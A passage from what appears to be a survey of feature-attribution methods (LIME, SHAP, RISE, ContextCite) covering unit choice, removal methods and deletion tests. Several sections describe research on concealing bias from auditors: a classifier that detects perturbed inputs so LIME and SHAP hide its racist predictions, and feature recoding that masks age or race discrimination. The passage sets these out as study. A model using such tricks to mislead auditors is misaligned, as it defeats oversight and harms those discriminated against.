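| Grid | Per pixel | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC | Per patch | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC | Per pixel | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

Replacing the grid with SLIC raised the per-patch results by 2.2 to 2.9 points. Changing the formula made a difference of at most 1.3 points within any row. Both methods produce about 49 patches, so SLIC's advantage can't come from having fewer units. The advantage is modest, though, and the comparison covers only two ways of drawing patches. Per-pixel scoring added 1.6 to 2.1 points on the grid and less on SLIC. It required no further runs of the network, so the gain comes from a better guess about how importance varies across patch borders.

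One large exception doesn't show in these averages. With only 50 randomly chosen copies per photograph, PDA and RISE scored 16.0, but LIME and SHAP scored 6.8. This is probably because LIME and SHAP fit a regression with 50 unknowns (one coefficient for each of the 49 patches, plus a constant), which can fit the noise in 50 copies perfectly. At 400 random copies, LIME reached 24.1 and the gap was gone.

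The choice of copies affected scores even more than the choice of patches. With thousands of copies per photograph, LIME's formula scored 25.8 points when each patch had a one-half probability of being covered. It scored 18.2 when the selection started with copies that had almost no patches or almost all patches covered, as KernelSHAP does by default. That selection method also produced a second gap between formulas, with PDA scoring 9.0 and SHAP 17.3 at 400 copies. Pihlgren and Främling are right that researchers overrate the importance of the formula, at least when there are many random copies, but units are only one of the choices that researchers neglect.

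#### Patches that follow objects

Segment Anything, the large network that outlined the coloured patches well in AttributionLab's hand-built networks, can supply whole objects as units. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) used it in place of LIME's usual algorithms on 100 ImageNet photographs and adjusted the other algorithms to give similar numbers of patches, about 21 per picture. Each explanation consisted of up to three patches with unusually high scores.

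They then removed the highlighted patches and counted how often the classifier, EfficientNetB4, changed its answer. In a separate check, they kept only the highlighted patches and counted how often the answer stayed the same. These are the results with standard LIME:

| Algorithm | Answer changes without the patches | Answer survives on the patches alone | Share of picture highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
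| Segment Anything | 72 | 77 | 0.17 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 0.15 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 0.12 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 0.12 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 0.12 |

Segment Anything has a large lead in the first column, but Watershed did slightly better in the second while highlighting less of the picture. One explanation is that removing a few superpixels takes away only part of an object, such as a dog's head, and the classifier can often recognise the dog from what remains, whereas removing an object-shaped unit takes away the whole dog. Segment Anything also led in the first column for three other networks, by between 3 points on a ConvNeXt and 16 on a ResNet.

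A stricter test removed patches one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, until the model's answer changed. Lower scores are better, and how Segment Anything compared depended on the version of LIME. With standard LIME, it scored 1.12, worse than SLIC (0.81) and Watershed (0.79). With three modified versions of LIME, it scored between 0.44 and 0.50 and beat all the other segmentation methods.

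Using whole objects as units makes it easier to find everything the classifier needs, but harder to tell which features of an object it uses. In one of Knab and colleagues' examples, LIME highlights the entire aircraft in a photograph of an airliner as a single unit. The map would look the same whether the classifier relied on the shape of the wings or the airline's name on the fuselage. Most users already assumed that the classifier based the answer "airliner" on the aircraft. Knab and colleagues therefore let the user split the top-scoring objects into parts and run LIME again.

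### Columns in a table

The units in a table depend on how someone decided to record each column. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) varied this for models trained on US census data. One model predicted whether a person in Virginia earned more than $50,000. In the explanation for one person, age was the most important feature, with a SHAP value of 0.99. The researchers then sorted ages into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each person's age with the median of its range. The model was the same, but age fell to fifth in importance, with a SHAP value of 0.37.

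For example, suppose each year of age adds 0.05 to a loan score and the average applicant is 44. For an applicant aged 30, the SHAP value of age is 0.05 × (30 − 44) = −0.7. If the lender records only "under 50" and the model receives that group's median age, 40, the value becomes 0.05 × (40 − 44) = −0.2. The second value is correct for a 40-year-old, but the applicant is 30. Unlike redrawing the outline of an image patch, this kind of recoding changes the model's input.

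A lender could exploit this to hide age discrimination from an auditor who sees only the prepared data. Hwang and colleagues used an optimisation program to choose age ranges that made age look as unimportant as possible. With two to seven ranges, the scores still added up to the model's original decision for between 88.6% and 97.4% of people, so checking the total would catch few of the altered explanations. In data on public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category brought the SHAP value of race close to zero, and the scores still matched 98% of decisions.

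They describe the model as fixed in these attacks, although their formal definition has the model trained on the recoded data. In their other experiments, where age moved by up to 20 places in the ranking, they retrained the model for every coding. Those shifts may partly reflect real differences between models, so they are weaker evidence about the explanations.

Recording one feature in several columns can also split its importance score. Hwang and colleagues describe a table with one column for "smoker: yes" and another for "smoker: no". Both columns record the same fact, but an explanation may assign importance to both or to only one. Race is usually coded across several such columns, so Hwang and colleagues add those columns' scores before ranking it.

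### Tokens, words, phrases and sentences

In text, the smallest available unit is the model's own token. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) consider tokens too fine for many purposes. Their method, MExGen, uses a grammar parser to divide a document into sentences, phrases of up to about ten words, and single words. It measures how much a model's summary or answer changes when some of these units are removed.

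One test compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, which groups tokens into clusters without a parser. The test removed the highest-scoring text first, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured the effect on the output. MExGen's version of LIME did better than PartitionSHAP in all five combinations of model and dataset, by margins between 1.0 and 4.0 on scores that ranged from about 10 to 61. But the two methods differ in how they calculate scores as well as in their units. Scoring MExGen's units simply by removing them one at a time beat PartitionSHAP in three of the five combinations, which suggests that the units help. But an ordinary LIME implementation given the same units did worse than MExGen's version of LIME, so the units can't account for all of its advantage over PartitionSHAP.

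In speech recognition, researchers can score a word by removing the stretch of sound that contains it or by adding up the scores of much shorter pieces. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) finds that removing the whole stretch is much less sensitive to how the sound is represented. We would expect this if the pieces interact.

Scores for single words are also less consistent between language models than scores for sentences. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) investigates whether an open model can stand in for a closed one when explaining an output. On its measure, the median agreement between two models' scores was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for words. Deleting one word usually changes little, so small differences between models affect the scores more. Word scores are therefore harder to carry over from one model to another, though the disagreement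 doesn't make them wrong for either model.

The best unit size can even depend on the scoring method. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces which parts of a conversation influenced a later message by Llama-3.1-8B. Sentences worked better than words when the scores came from the model's average attention weights, probably because attention often concentrates on punctuation and other uninformative tokens, and averaging over a sentence smooths out these spikes. Words worked better with AttnTrace, another attention-based method, and raised the share of true sources found by 0.28 on one set of conversations. AttnTrace needs many more runs when the units are words, so *Tokengeist* used sentences anyway. The comparison covered only 20 conversations.

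Users may also need small units to answer some questions. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that sentence-level scores give limited help to a reader who wants to check a year or a name in a model's answer. Someone deciding which paragraph of a contract to reread may find sentence-level scores more useful.

#### Leaving out the small words

Another way to reduce the number of units is to score only the words that seem meaningful. In *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025) use ConceptX, which scores only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs and leaves words such as "the" in place. They tested it on 240 prompts that ended with "You are a woman." or "You are a man." and tended to produce stereotyped answers. ConceptX ranked "woman" or "man" first or second in more than half of cases for each of three language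 models. TokenSHAP, which scores every token, did so in fewer than 10%.

Part of this difference comes from ranking fewer words. If a prompt has 20 words and 8 of them carry meaning, a random ranking puts the gender word in the top two 10% of the time among all 20 words and 25% of the time among the 8. The methods also measure changes in the answer differently, and nobody checked whether the gender word affected the answer to each prompt.

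The drawback is that ConceptX doesn't score words like "not", "no" and "without". A word that is not a unit stays in every copy, so it can never receive a score, however much the output depends on it. In the invented sentiment model from earlier, keeping "not" fixed leaves only two texts to compare, "not" at 0.4 and "not bad" at 0.8. "Bad" would then score +0.4, meaning that it makes the text more positive, and "not" would be missing from the explanation.

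Amara and colleagues saw signs of this problem in film reviews. They removed the word each method ranked highest and measured how far the review's sentiment shifted. For explanations of Gemma-3-4B, the shift was 0.333 with TokenSHAP and at most 0.297 with ConceptX. For explanations of Mistral-7B, the shift was slightly larger with ConceptX, at 0.253, than with TokenSHAP, at 0.236. The researchers conclude that Gemma relies more on words such as "not". However, the shifts are only indirect evidence of what Gemma or Mistral relies on, because a separate sentiment classifier measured them.

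### Starting coarse and then refining

Small units can split a cue's score into parts too small to distinguish from noise, while large units combine the cue with whatever surrounds it. MExGen therefore scores sentences first and divides only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words, much as Knab and colleagues split the top-scoring objects in a photograph. This also takes fewer runs of the model. For a document with 20 sentences of 20 words each, removing every word one at a time takes 400 runs. Removing each sentence and then each word in the three highest-scoring sentences takes 80.

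The saving depends on the assumption that a sentence containing an important word is itself important. Suppose a hotel review contains "The room was filthy but the staff were wonderful", and deleting "filthy" raises the model's output by 0.3 while deleting "wonderful" lowers it by 0.3. Deleting the whole sentence might then leave the output unchanged. In their experiments on summaries, Monteiro Paes and colleagues refined at most three sentences, and only those that scored at least about a third to a half of the highest score. With these settings, the hotel sentence would not be refined, and neither word would appear in the explanation. To find such pairs, the user would also have to score the words in low-scoring sentences, which would eliminate most of the saving.

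## Experiments that change how a unit is removed

A developer can also keep the units fixed and change what replaces them. Removing a patch from an image could mean filling in the background, placing another object in front, or leaving a hole. Sokol and Flach would prefer to fill in the background or hide the patch behind another object, but both methods are hard to automate and work mainly when each patch is a complete object. Software usually paints the patch a solid colour instead, which produces an unrealistic picture.

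A program can delete words from a sentence, but what remains may not be something a person would write. For example, "The movie was bad" can become "movie bad". Broken sentences and photographs with patches painted over are off-distribution inputs, meaning they are unlike the model's training data. If the output changes, the cause may be the missing content or the unusual input that remains.

### Average colours and solid colours

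By default, LIME removes a superpixel by filling it with its own average colour. Sokol and Flach show that this can remove little information. The Inception v3 network classifies one of their photographs as "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. When they filled every superpixel but one with its average colour, the probability was still 77%. When they filled the same superpixels with black, it was 9%. Removing them therefore lowered the probability by 6 percentage points with one fill and by 74 with the other.

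The average colours leave a coarse mosaic of the dog in which the borders between patches still trace some of its outlines, while filling the patches with black hides those borders.

Sokol and Flach then compared eight ways of colouring segments on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. They used black, white, red, green, blue, pink, a random colour for each segment, and each segment's average colour. They divided the photographs into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 segments and covered increasing numbers of them, making 20 random selections at each step. They recorded the squared change in the network's probability for its original answer. Covering segments with their average colour changed the output least, and the gap widened as the segments became smaller and more uniform. The other seven colourings had very similar effects.

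Sokol and Flach advise against filling patches with average colours, and their experiment is good evidence that average colours leave information behind. It doesn't show that solid colours remove a patch properly, because nobody knows how far the model's output should fall when half of a dog is missing. A solid colour may lower the output more than the missing content alone would.

### Black patches and crossword puzzles

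Covering part of an image with a solid colour can add evidence as well as remove it, as Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They divided ImageNet photographs into 196 squares and blacked out some of them, which can make a photograph look a little like a crossword. In one example, ResNet-50, a convolutional network, stopped recognising a flatworm and answered "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black.

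The same thing happened across 10,000 photographs. With half of the squares black, the network gave a few answers far too often, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of its new answers were unrelated to the original content. It also changed its answer quickly when the researchers first blacked out the squares that seemed least relevant, which are typically background. Results were similar with other solid colours or random coloured noise instead of black, with superpixels instead of squares, and with four other convolutional networks. Very large squares reduced the effect.

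These results matter for LIME because it usually removes about half of the patches from each copy of a photograph. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on each photograph with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked square patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the lists agreed little more than random lists would. Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 share about two. Since the network, the photograph and the units were the same, the differences must come from the fill colour or from sampling noise. Noise may have contributed, because LIME estimated 196 scores from 1,000 copies.

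Sokol and Flach's solid colours had similar effects on average, but the highest-ranked patches could still differ from one colour to another. An explanation has to get both the ranking and the average effect right.

Jain and colleagues also ran a deletion test, removing the top-ranked squares and checking whether the network's answer changed. On ResNet-50, LIME explanations made for that network did no better than random lists or explanations made for a different network. The test blacks out squares, which changes the answer almost wherever they are, so this result doesn't prove that the explanations were worthless.

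With a heavy blur, predictions drifted less towards unrelated classes. But a person can still roughly tell what an entirely blurred photograph shows, so blurring, like average colours, leaves some of the content in the picture. Harsher replacements introduce new content instead.

In *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022) prefer gentle changes because the altered pictures look more natural. They blurred patches, added noise or changed the contrast instead of painting over them. They then compared the explanation of a clear picture with that of a distorted version. When the alteration matched the distortion and they used LIME's usual closeness weights, the two explanations were at least as similar as under default LIME. But they measured similarity by the squared difference between the scores, so a weak alteration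 can look stable merely because it makes every score small. The test also covers only 25 original pictures, and a stable explanation can still be wrong.

### Leaving patches out altogether

A vision transformer divides a picture into squares and turns each into a token that also encodes its position. It can process any number of tokens, so removed squares don't need a fill colour. Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens for those squares and ran the network on the rest.

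The vision transformer in the experiment is similar in size to ResNet-50. With tokens missing, it usually kept its answer or gave a related one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm, rather than favouring a few unrelated classes. In the deletion test, deletions guided by the transformer's own LIME explanations changed the most answers, followed by those guided by explanations for a copy of the network trained from a different random start. Deletions based on random lists or ResNet-50's explanations changed few answers.

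In another experiment, each network identified all the kinds of object in a picture. Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 pictures, taking care not to cover other objects. The transformer's predictions for the remaining objects changed less than ResNet-50's. Some change would be reasonable, since a person in tennis clothes is evidence of a racket, but both networks were given the same pictures.

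Part of the improvement comes from the type of network, since the transformer also performed much better than ResNet-50 when the squares were black. Dropping the tokens worked even better, but it requires access to the model's internals, which LIME otherwise doesn't need. If a superpixel covers part of a square, the whole square must be dropped.

To reduce the effect of black patches on convolutional networks, Jain and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 on photographs with half of the squares blacked out. Black squares then changed its answers much less often, and the deletion test could distinguish the new network's LIME explanations from random lists. Training took about 20 hours on four graphics processors, which is a small amount of computation by current standards. The bigger drawback is that this produces a different network, whose explanations may not hold for the original. The same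 training hardly changed the vision transformer's behaviour, which suggests that missing tokens had little effect on it even before the training.

### Deleting and masking words

Unfamiliar inputs are a problem even though the change in output is real. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain why with an imaginary BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain its output for a word, a program replaces the word with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. The score is then

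$$f(\text{word})-f(\text{mask}).$$

The dictionary doesn't contain the mask token, so the second term, the classifier's output for the mask, depends largely on accidents such as the network's random starting weights. Suppose two such classifiers agree on every word and both give "decent" a 0.7 probability of being positive. If one gives the mask 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9, "decent" scores +0.2 in the first and −0.2 in the second.

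Both scores correctly measure what happened when the mask replaced the word. Hase and colleagues object that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned about that word from its data. They call such scores "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that don't mean what people take them to mean.

They also compared five removal methods on BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, using film reviews and pairs of sentences. At random, they chose 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and then did one of the following:

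- deleted the tokens;
- replaced them with the mask token;
- replaced their embeddings with zeros;
- prevented the other tokens from drawing on them through attention;
- averaged the classifier's outputs over replacements suggested by a language model.

Each method removed the same tokens, so Hase and colleagues took a smaller loss of accuracy to mean that the altered texts were closer to the model's training data. Masking tokens and blocking attention to them reduced accuracy the least. Deleting tokens, which is LIME's default for text, lowered accuracy on film reviews by up to 4.7 percentage points more than blocking attention did, and replacing tokens with zeros lowered it by up to 10.5 points more than masking.

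The language model's replacements were often more than 10 points worse than the best method, although they should produce the most natural text. This may be because the new words add evidence of their own. If a language model replaces 80% of a review, the new review may express a different opinion, and a correct classification will no longer match the old label. Accuracy therefore depends on more than how familiar the text is.

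No placeholder is best in every case. For one of the cues that Bastings and colleagues planted, LIME was more precise with the "unknown word" token than with the mask token.

### Fluent rewrites

Large language models can now fill gaps much more fluently. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses one to replace words instead of deleting them. The program masks some of the words in a text, and the language model fills the gaps without changing the other words. It writes 20 versions of each text, with instructions to preserve the classifier's original label in half of them and to change it in the other half. The program then fits a linear surrogate, as LIME does.

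The test used BERT classifiers with 50 film reviews, 50 hateful or offensive posts and 50 ungrammatical sentences. People had marked the words that justified each label. The table gives the ROC-AUC, the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so a random ranking would score 0.5. LLiMe is an earlier method in which the language model may paraphrase the whole text freely.

| Method | Reviews | Posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
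|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| LIME-LLM with GPT-4.1 | 0.578 | 0.550 | 0.578 |
| LIME-LLM with Gemini 3 Flash | 0.682 | 0.659 | 0.544 |

In its main version, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, LIME-LLM beat the other methods on all three kinds of text. On a second measure, which gives more weight to the highest-ranked words, Integrated Gradients scored higher on reviews and posts. Both measures test agreement with words that people marked, so they show how plausible an explanation is to people, not how faithful it is to what the model uses.

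LIME's score of 0.255 also looks odd because it is far below chance. Reversing its rankings would give 0.745, better than any method in the table. Perhaps the scores had the wrong sign, which would happen if LIME explained the label "grammatical" for sentences that the classifier had called ungrammatical. The large improvement over LIME may therefore be weak evidence about deletion.

#### The rewriter's assumptions

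Replacing a masked word using a language model measures the effect of swapping the original word for the new one. Suppose the model is told to make "The film was bad" positive by replacing the masked word "The". It might write "Neither film was bad". The classifier's output changes, and the surrogate attributes the change to "The", although "Neither" caused it.

LIME-LLM also tends to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. The language model can then easily reverse the label, which gives those words high scores. Mihaila and colleagues also refined the instructions on practice texts with marked words, and Claude marked the words in the reviews and the ungrammatical sentences. Some of the agreement with people may therefore come from what the language model has learned about which words people find important.

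The last three rows of the table support this concern. They use the same classifiers and texts, but changing the rewriter changes the result by about 0.10 for reviews and 0.11 for posts. LIME-LLM's lead over Integrated Gradients is only 0.02 for reviews and 0.05 for posts. Twenty versions are also few for a 20-word sentence, because a linear surrogate would have more coefficients than data points and would depend heavily on its complexity penalty.

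Language models may refuse some rewrites. LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the hateful or offensive posts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

Planted cues would test rewriting better. A person has no reason to think "#0" matters in a film review, so a high score for it would have to come from the classifier's behaviour.

### A classifier that recognises altered inputs

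Natural replacements do have one clear advantage, which is that a model can't easily tell them from real inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that exploit the difference. Each one has the form

$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x)&\text{if }x\text{ looks like a real record,}\\ \psi(x)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is a biased classifier and $\psi$ is a harmless one. In an experiment on 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS data, $f$ predicted high risk for every African American defendant and low risk for everyone else, while $\psi$ used an invented feature unrelated to race. To choose between them for each input, Slack and colleagues trained a random forest to distinguish real records from copies with random noise added to each value. LIME perturbs a table this way when it doesn't divide the columns into ranges.

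On defendants not used in training, the combined classifier always made the same prediction as the racist one, but LIME ranked the invented feature first for all of them. For one defendant, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the invented feature's coefficient had a magnitude of 0.42. A version designed to fool SHAP kept race out of first place for 84% of defendants, though it matched the racist classifier's predictions only 91% of the time.

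The racist classifier and the combined one give the same output for every real defendant in that test, yet LIME gives them completely different explanations. This happens because LIME's scores depend almost entirely on the model's outputs for altered copies of real inputs. The scores describe how the model treats real people only if it treats the copies in the same way. Anyone who relies on an explanation built from unnatural inputs has to assume that it does, and the explanation provides no evidence for that assumption.

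Slack and colleagues tested only tables, but in principle their attack works on any input if a detector can recognise the altered copies. Grey patches in a photograph, for example, would be easy to detect. The attack fails when the detector can't distinguish the copies from real inputs, and LIME and SHAP then both ranked race first. Changing the width of LIME's closeness weights didn't stop the attack, because that only reweights the artificial records. Using a second removal method can help, since classifiers built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP. An auditor could also change only the race in a real record, and the record would probably still look real to the detector.

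The experiment proves that deceptive models are possible, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. An ordinary model can also behave so differently on altered copies of an input that its explanation is uninformative. For example, ResNet-50 can predict "crossword puzzle" when half of a photograph is black, though nobody designed it to do so.

### Training on removals

Masking every word tests whether a text model handles masks sensibly. With no words left, a model can do no better than always choosing the most common class. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that. Models that also saw masked texts during fine-tuning passed the test. They lost no accuracy on unmasked texts, but they needed roughly twice as many passes through the data, and training was unstable on two of the tasks.

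Hase and colleagues similarly added a copy of every training text, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. But it made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing tokens and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods.

Training classifiers on texts with words removed also changed how important words appeared to be. In one comparison, the classifiers answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, and a random search looked for the words whose removal would lower their confidence the most. Confidence fell by an average of 56 percentage points for ordinary models and 32 for those trained on removals. Some of the 56-point drop may therefore have occurred because texts with missing words were unfamiliar to the ordinary models. But training on removals also produces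 a different model, which could account for the difference too.

Madsen and colleagues turn the idea into a rule. They define the importance of token $i$ for an output $y$ as

$$\alpha_i=\ell_y(\mathbf{x})-\ell_y(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}),$$

where $\ell_y$ is the model's raw score for $y$ and $\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}$ is the text without that token. They consider this meaningful only if the model's training included such removals, or at least prepared the model for them. Otherwise, the second term only shows how the model extrapolates to inputs it has never encountered. The rule excludes most existing explanations of large language models, because standard training on predicting the next word involves no masks.

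They built Steerling-8B to satisfy the rule. During training, they masked a random share of the tokens in each block of text, from almost none to almost all, and the model learned to restore them, so the mask came to mean "no information here". However, its input scores come from Integrated Gradients, which blends the embeddings of the mask and the real token in many small steps. Only the two ends of that path occur in training, so by a strict reading of the rule, the steps in between are unfamiliar too.

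Developers have to plan for explanations before they train the model, which is the main drawback. Madsen and colleagues recommend masking from the start, since adding it in fine-tuning gives weaker guarantees. The effect on performance is harder to determine, because Steerling-8B also has a module of labelled concepts, about 4% of its parameters, that removal doesn't require. Madsen and colleagues measured the effect of adding this module, not the effect of masking alone. The small classifiers give a cleaner estimate. Masking lowered their accuracy by less than a percentage point or required about twice as much fine-tuning.

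The rule is probably too strict. Jain and colleagues' vision transformer handled missing tokens well without special training, and training it on removals made little difference. Developers could therefore accept a removal method if the model passes checks like theirs.

Training a model on inputs with words removed doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either. Suppose many angry reviews contain both "terrible" and "refund". When a review is intact, the model may rely on "terrible" alone, so deleting "refund" doesn't change the output. But a model trained on reviews with missing words will learn to use "refund" when "terrible" is gone. LIME averages over copies of the review with many words missing, so it would give "refund" a substantial score, even though the output for the full review doesn't depend on it.

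## Deletion tests where the right answer is unknown

For most models, nobody has planted a cue or set the weights by hand, so researchers have no right answer to compare an explanation with. Instead, they remove the words the explanation ranks highest. If the ranking is correct, this should change the output more than removing other words.

### Removing the top words, or keeping only them

Let $f(x)$ be the probability that a model gives its original answer on the text $x$. Let $x_{-k}$ be the text without its $k$ highest-ranked units, and $x_{+k}$ those $k$ units alone. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, uses two standard measures, which average the change in output over a set $K$ of cut-offs:

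$$\text{comprehensiveness}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\bigl[f(x)-f(x_{-k})\bigr],\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\bigl[f(x)-f(x_{+k})\bigr].$$

The cut-offs are 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the units, rounded up. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing its top units lowers the output. It also has low sufficiency, despite the name, because keeping only the top units should leave the output close to its original value.

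Petsiuk and colleagues evaluated RISE with deletion and insertion curves, which cover the whole ranking, as the tests on scanned documents do. Researchers usually report the area under each curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

These measures can disagree. Suppose a sentiment model is given "not bad, never dull" and outputs 0.9 if either "not bad" or "never dull" is complete, and 0.3 otherwise. Ranking A orders the words "not", "bad", "never", "dull", while ranking B orders them "not", "never", "bad", "dull". For a four-word text, Delaunay's cut-offs reduce to one word and two words.

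With ranking A, removing "not" and then "bad" leaves "never dull" complete, so the output stays at 0.9 after each removal and comprehensiveness is 0. With ranking B, the second removal breaks the other phrase too, so the output falls to 0.3 and comprehensiveness is (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3.

| Measure | Better when | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | High | 0 | 0.3 |
| Sufficiency | Low | 0.3 | 0.6 |
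| Area under deletion curve | Low | 0.675 | 0.525 |
| Area under insertion curve | High | 0.675 | 0.525 |

Ranking B scores better on both measures that remove top words, because breaking both phrases is the quickest way to lose the positive answer. Ranking A scores better on both measures that keep top words, because keeping one phrase whole is the quickest way to preserve that answer. The four words have the same role in this model, so each has a Shapley value of 0.15 and neither ranking is more faithful. The order in which a program lists tied words determines the result.

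### Predicting fresh removals

A stricter test uses the scores themselves and not just their order. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, apply it to language models that answer questions about documents or summarise them. Their units are usually sentences of the document. They draw new random vectors $v_1,\dots,v_m$ of zeros and ones, delete the sentences marked zero, and record the probability $f(v_i)$ that the model would still write its original response. The prediction for each copy is the sum of the scores $w$ of the sentences that remain. The result is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two lists:

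$$\rho\bigl(\{f(v_1),\dots,f(v_m)\},\ \{w\cdot v_1,\dots,w\cdot v_m\}\bigr).$$

A value of 1 means the scores put all the copies in the right order. For "not bad, never dull", giving all four words the same score produces a correlation of 0.78 over the 16 possible copies, whichever word comes first in the list. Removing one word at a time gives every word a score of zero, so those scores predict nothing.

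Rank correlation ignores the size of the errors, so some researchers calculate R squared on the fresh copies instead. In the same example, least squares gives each word 0.225 and has an R squared of 0.57. The Shapley values of 0.15, added to the output for an empty text, have an R squared of 0.49. The two explanations have the same rank correlation, but the Shapley values must add up to the total change of 0.6, which makes them too small to predict the copies with only some words deleted as well as the least squares values do.

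ContextCite is a variant of LIME. It fits a sparse linear surrogate to the log-odds of the response, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a linear formula can give values below 0 or above 1, which probabilities cannot take. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With only 32 altered copies per response, it matched or beat one-at-a-time removal, attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning at predicting the effects of random removals and at finding the sentences whose removal lowered the probability most. In one example, 32 copies were enough for a document of 98 sentences, because only two sentences mattered much and their effects were nearly additive.

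### An audit of small decision models

Delaunay's November 2026 audit covers typed decision models, which are language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Because they don't generate text, an explanation that needs hundreds of runs takes under a minute on most of them. The deletion tests used six such models with 0.4 to 9 billion parameters and a general-purpose model for comparison. The inputs were 60 sentence pairs from the e-SNLI dataset, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, and 40 invented emergency-room notes.

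KernelSHAP did clearly better than one-at-a-time removal on comprehensiveness and on the deletion curve for all six models. One note shows why removing many words together can help. It describes a man with "sudden facial droop and slurred speech", and one model gave a probability of 0.987 that he needed immediate care. Either symptom was enough for that prediction, so deleting any single word changed the probability by less than 0.01. One-at-a-time removal ranked "minutes" first and "glasses" third, while LIME, which removes many words together, ranked "droop", "slurred", "sudden" and "speech" as the top four.

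The fullest results are for Tev1-0.8B, one of the smaller models. These are its averages for the sentence pairs when it chose between three answers:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.591 | 0.277 | 0.320 | 0.790 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.289 | 0.238 | 0.746 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.260 | 0.197 | 0.774 |
| KernelSHAP on log-odds | 0.664 | 0.287 | 0.196 | 0.740 |
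| Random order | 0.195 | 0.528 | 0.510 | 0.493 |

Every method beats a random order by a wide margin, but the best method differs by column. One-at-a-time removal ranks first on insertion and, apart from the random order, last on comprehensiveness. It also ranked first on insertion when the model answered a yes-or-no question about the same pairs. It probably does well on insertion because it gives top ranks to words necessary for the answer, and an insertion curve can rise only after those words are restored. Methods that remove words together decisively beat it on comprehensiveness and deletion but not in the other two columns, contrary to Delaunay's claim that they do so in every setting.

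On yes-or-no questions about the emergency notes, KernelSHAP on log-odds had a sufficiency score of −0.124, which means the top words alone made the model more confident than the whole note did. Under the sufficiency formula, this scores better than preserving the original probability exactly.

#### Words, pieces of words and masks

Delaunay repeated the test using the model's own tokens as units instead of whole words. The comprehensiveness of the four real methods changed by at most 0.02. That of a random order rose by up to 0.045, perhaps because deleting a fifth of the tokens damages more than a fifth of the words. So the choice between words and tokens mattered little for this model, and explanations can use words, which are easier to read, with almost no loss on this measure.

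The removal method mattered more. Delaunay kept the same rankings but replaced the top words with a mask token instead of deleting them. KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness on the three-answer task fell from 0.658 to 0.584, while that of a random order rose from 0.195 to 0.297. KernelSHAP's lead over random shrank from 0.463 to 0.287. Delaunay attributes the lower scores to the model never having seen mask tokens in training. An unfamiliar symbol could also explain the higher random score, since it can disturb the output wherever it appears. Without a random baseline, comprehensiveness would not separate that disturbance from the effect of losing important words.

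### Influence that passes through generated text

Deletion tests are also difficult when a model reasons in writing, because it reads its own earlier sentences as well as the prompt. To explain one sentence of a response, Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete parts of the document and keep the response's earlier sentences fixed. If one of those sentences has already copied the crucial fact, deleting its source from the document may change very little.

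*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents a method called CAGE. An existing explanation method first scores the direct influence of every earlier sentence on each generated sentence. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1. It then traces the influence back to the prompt along every path.

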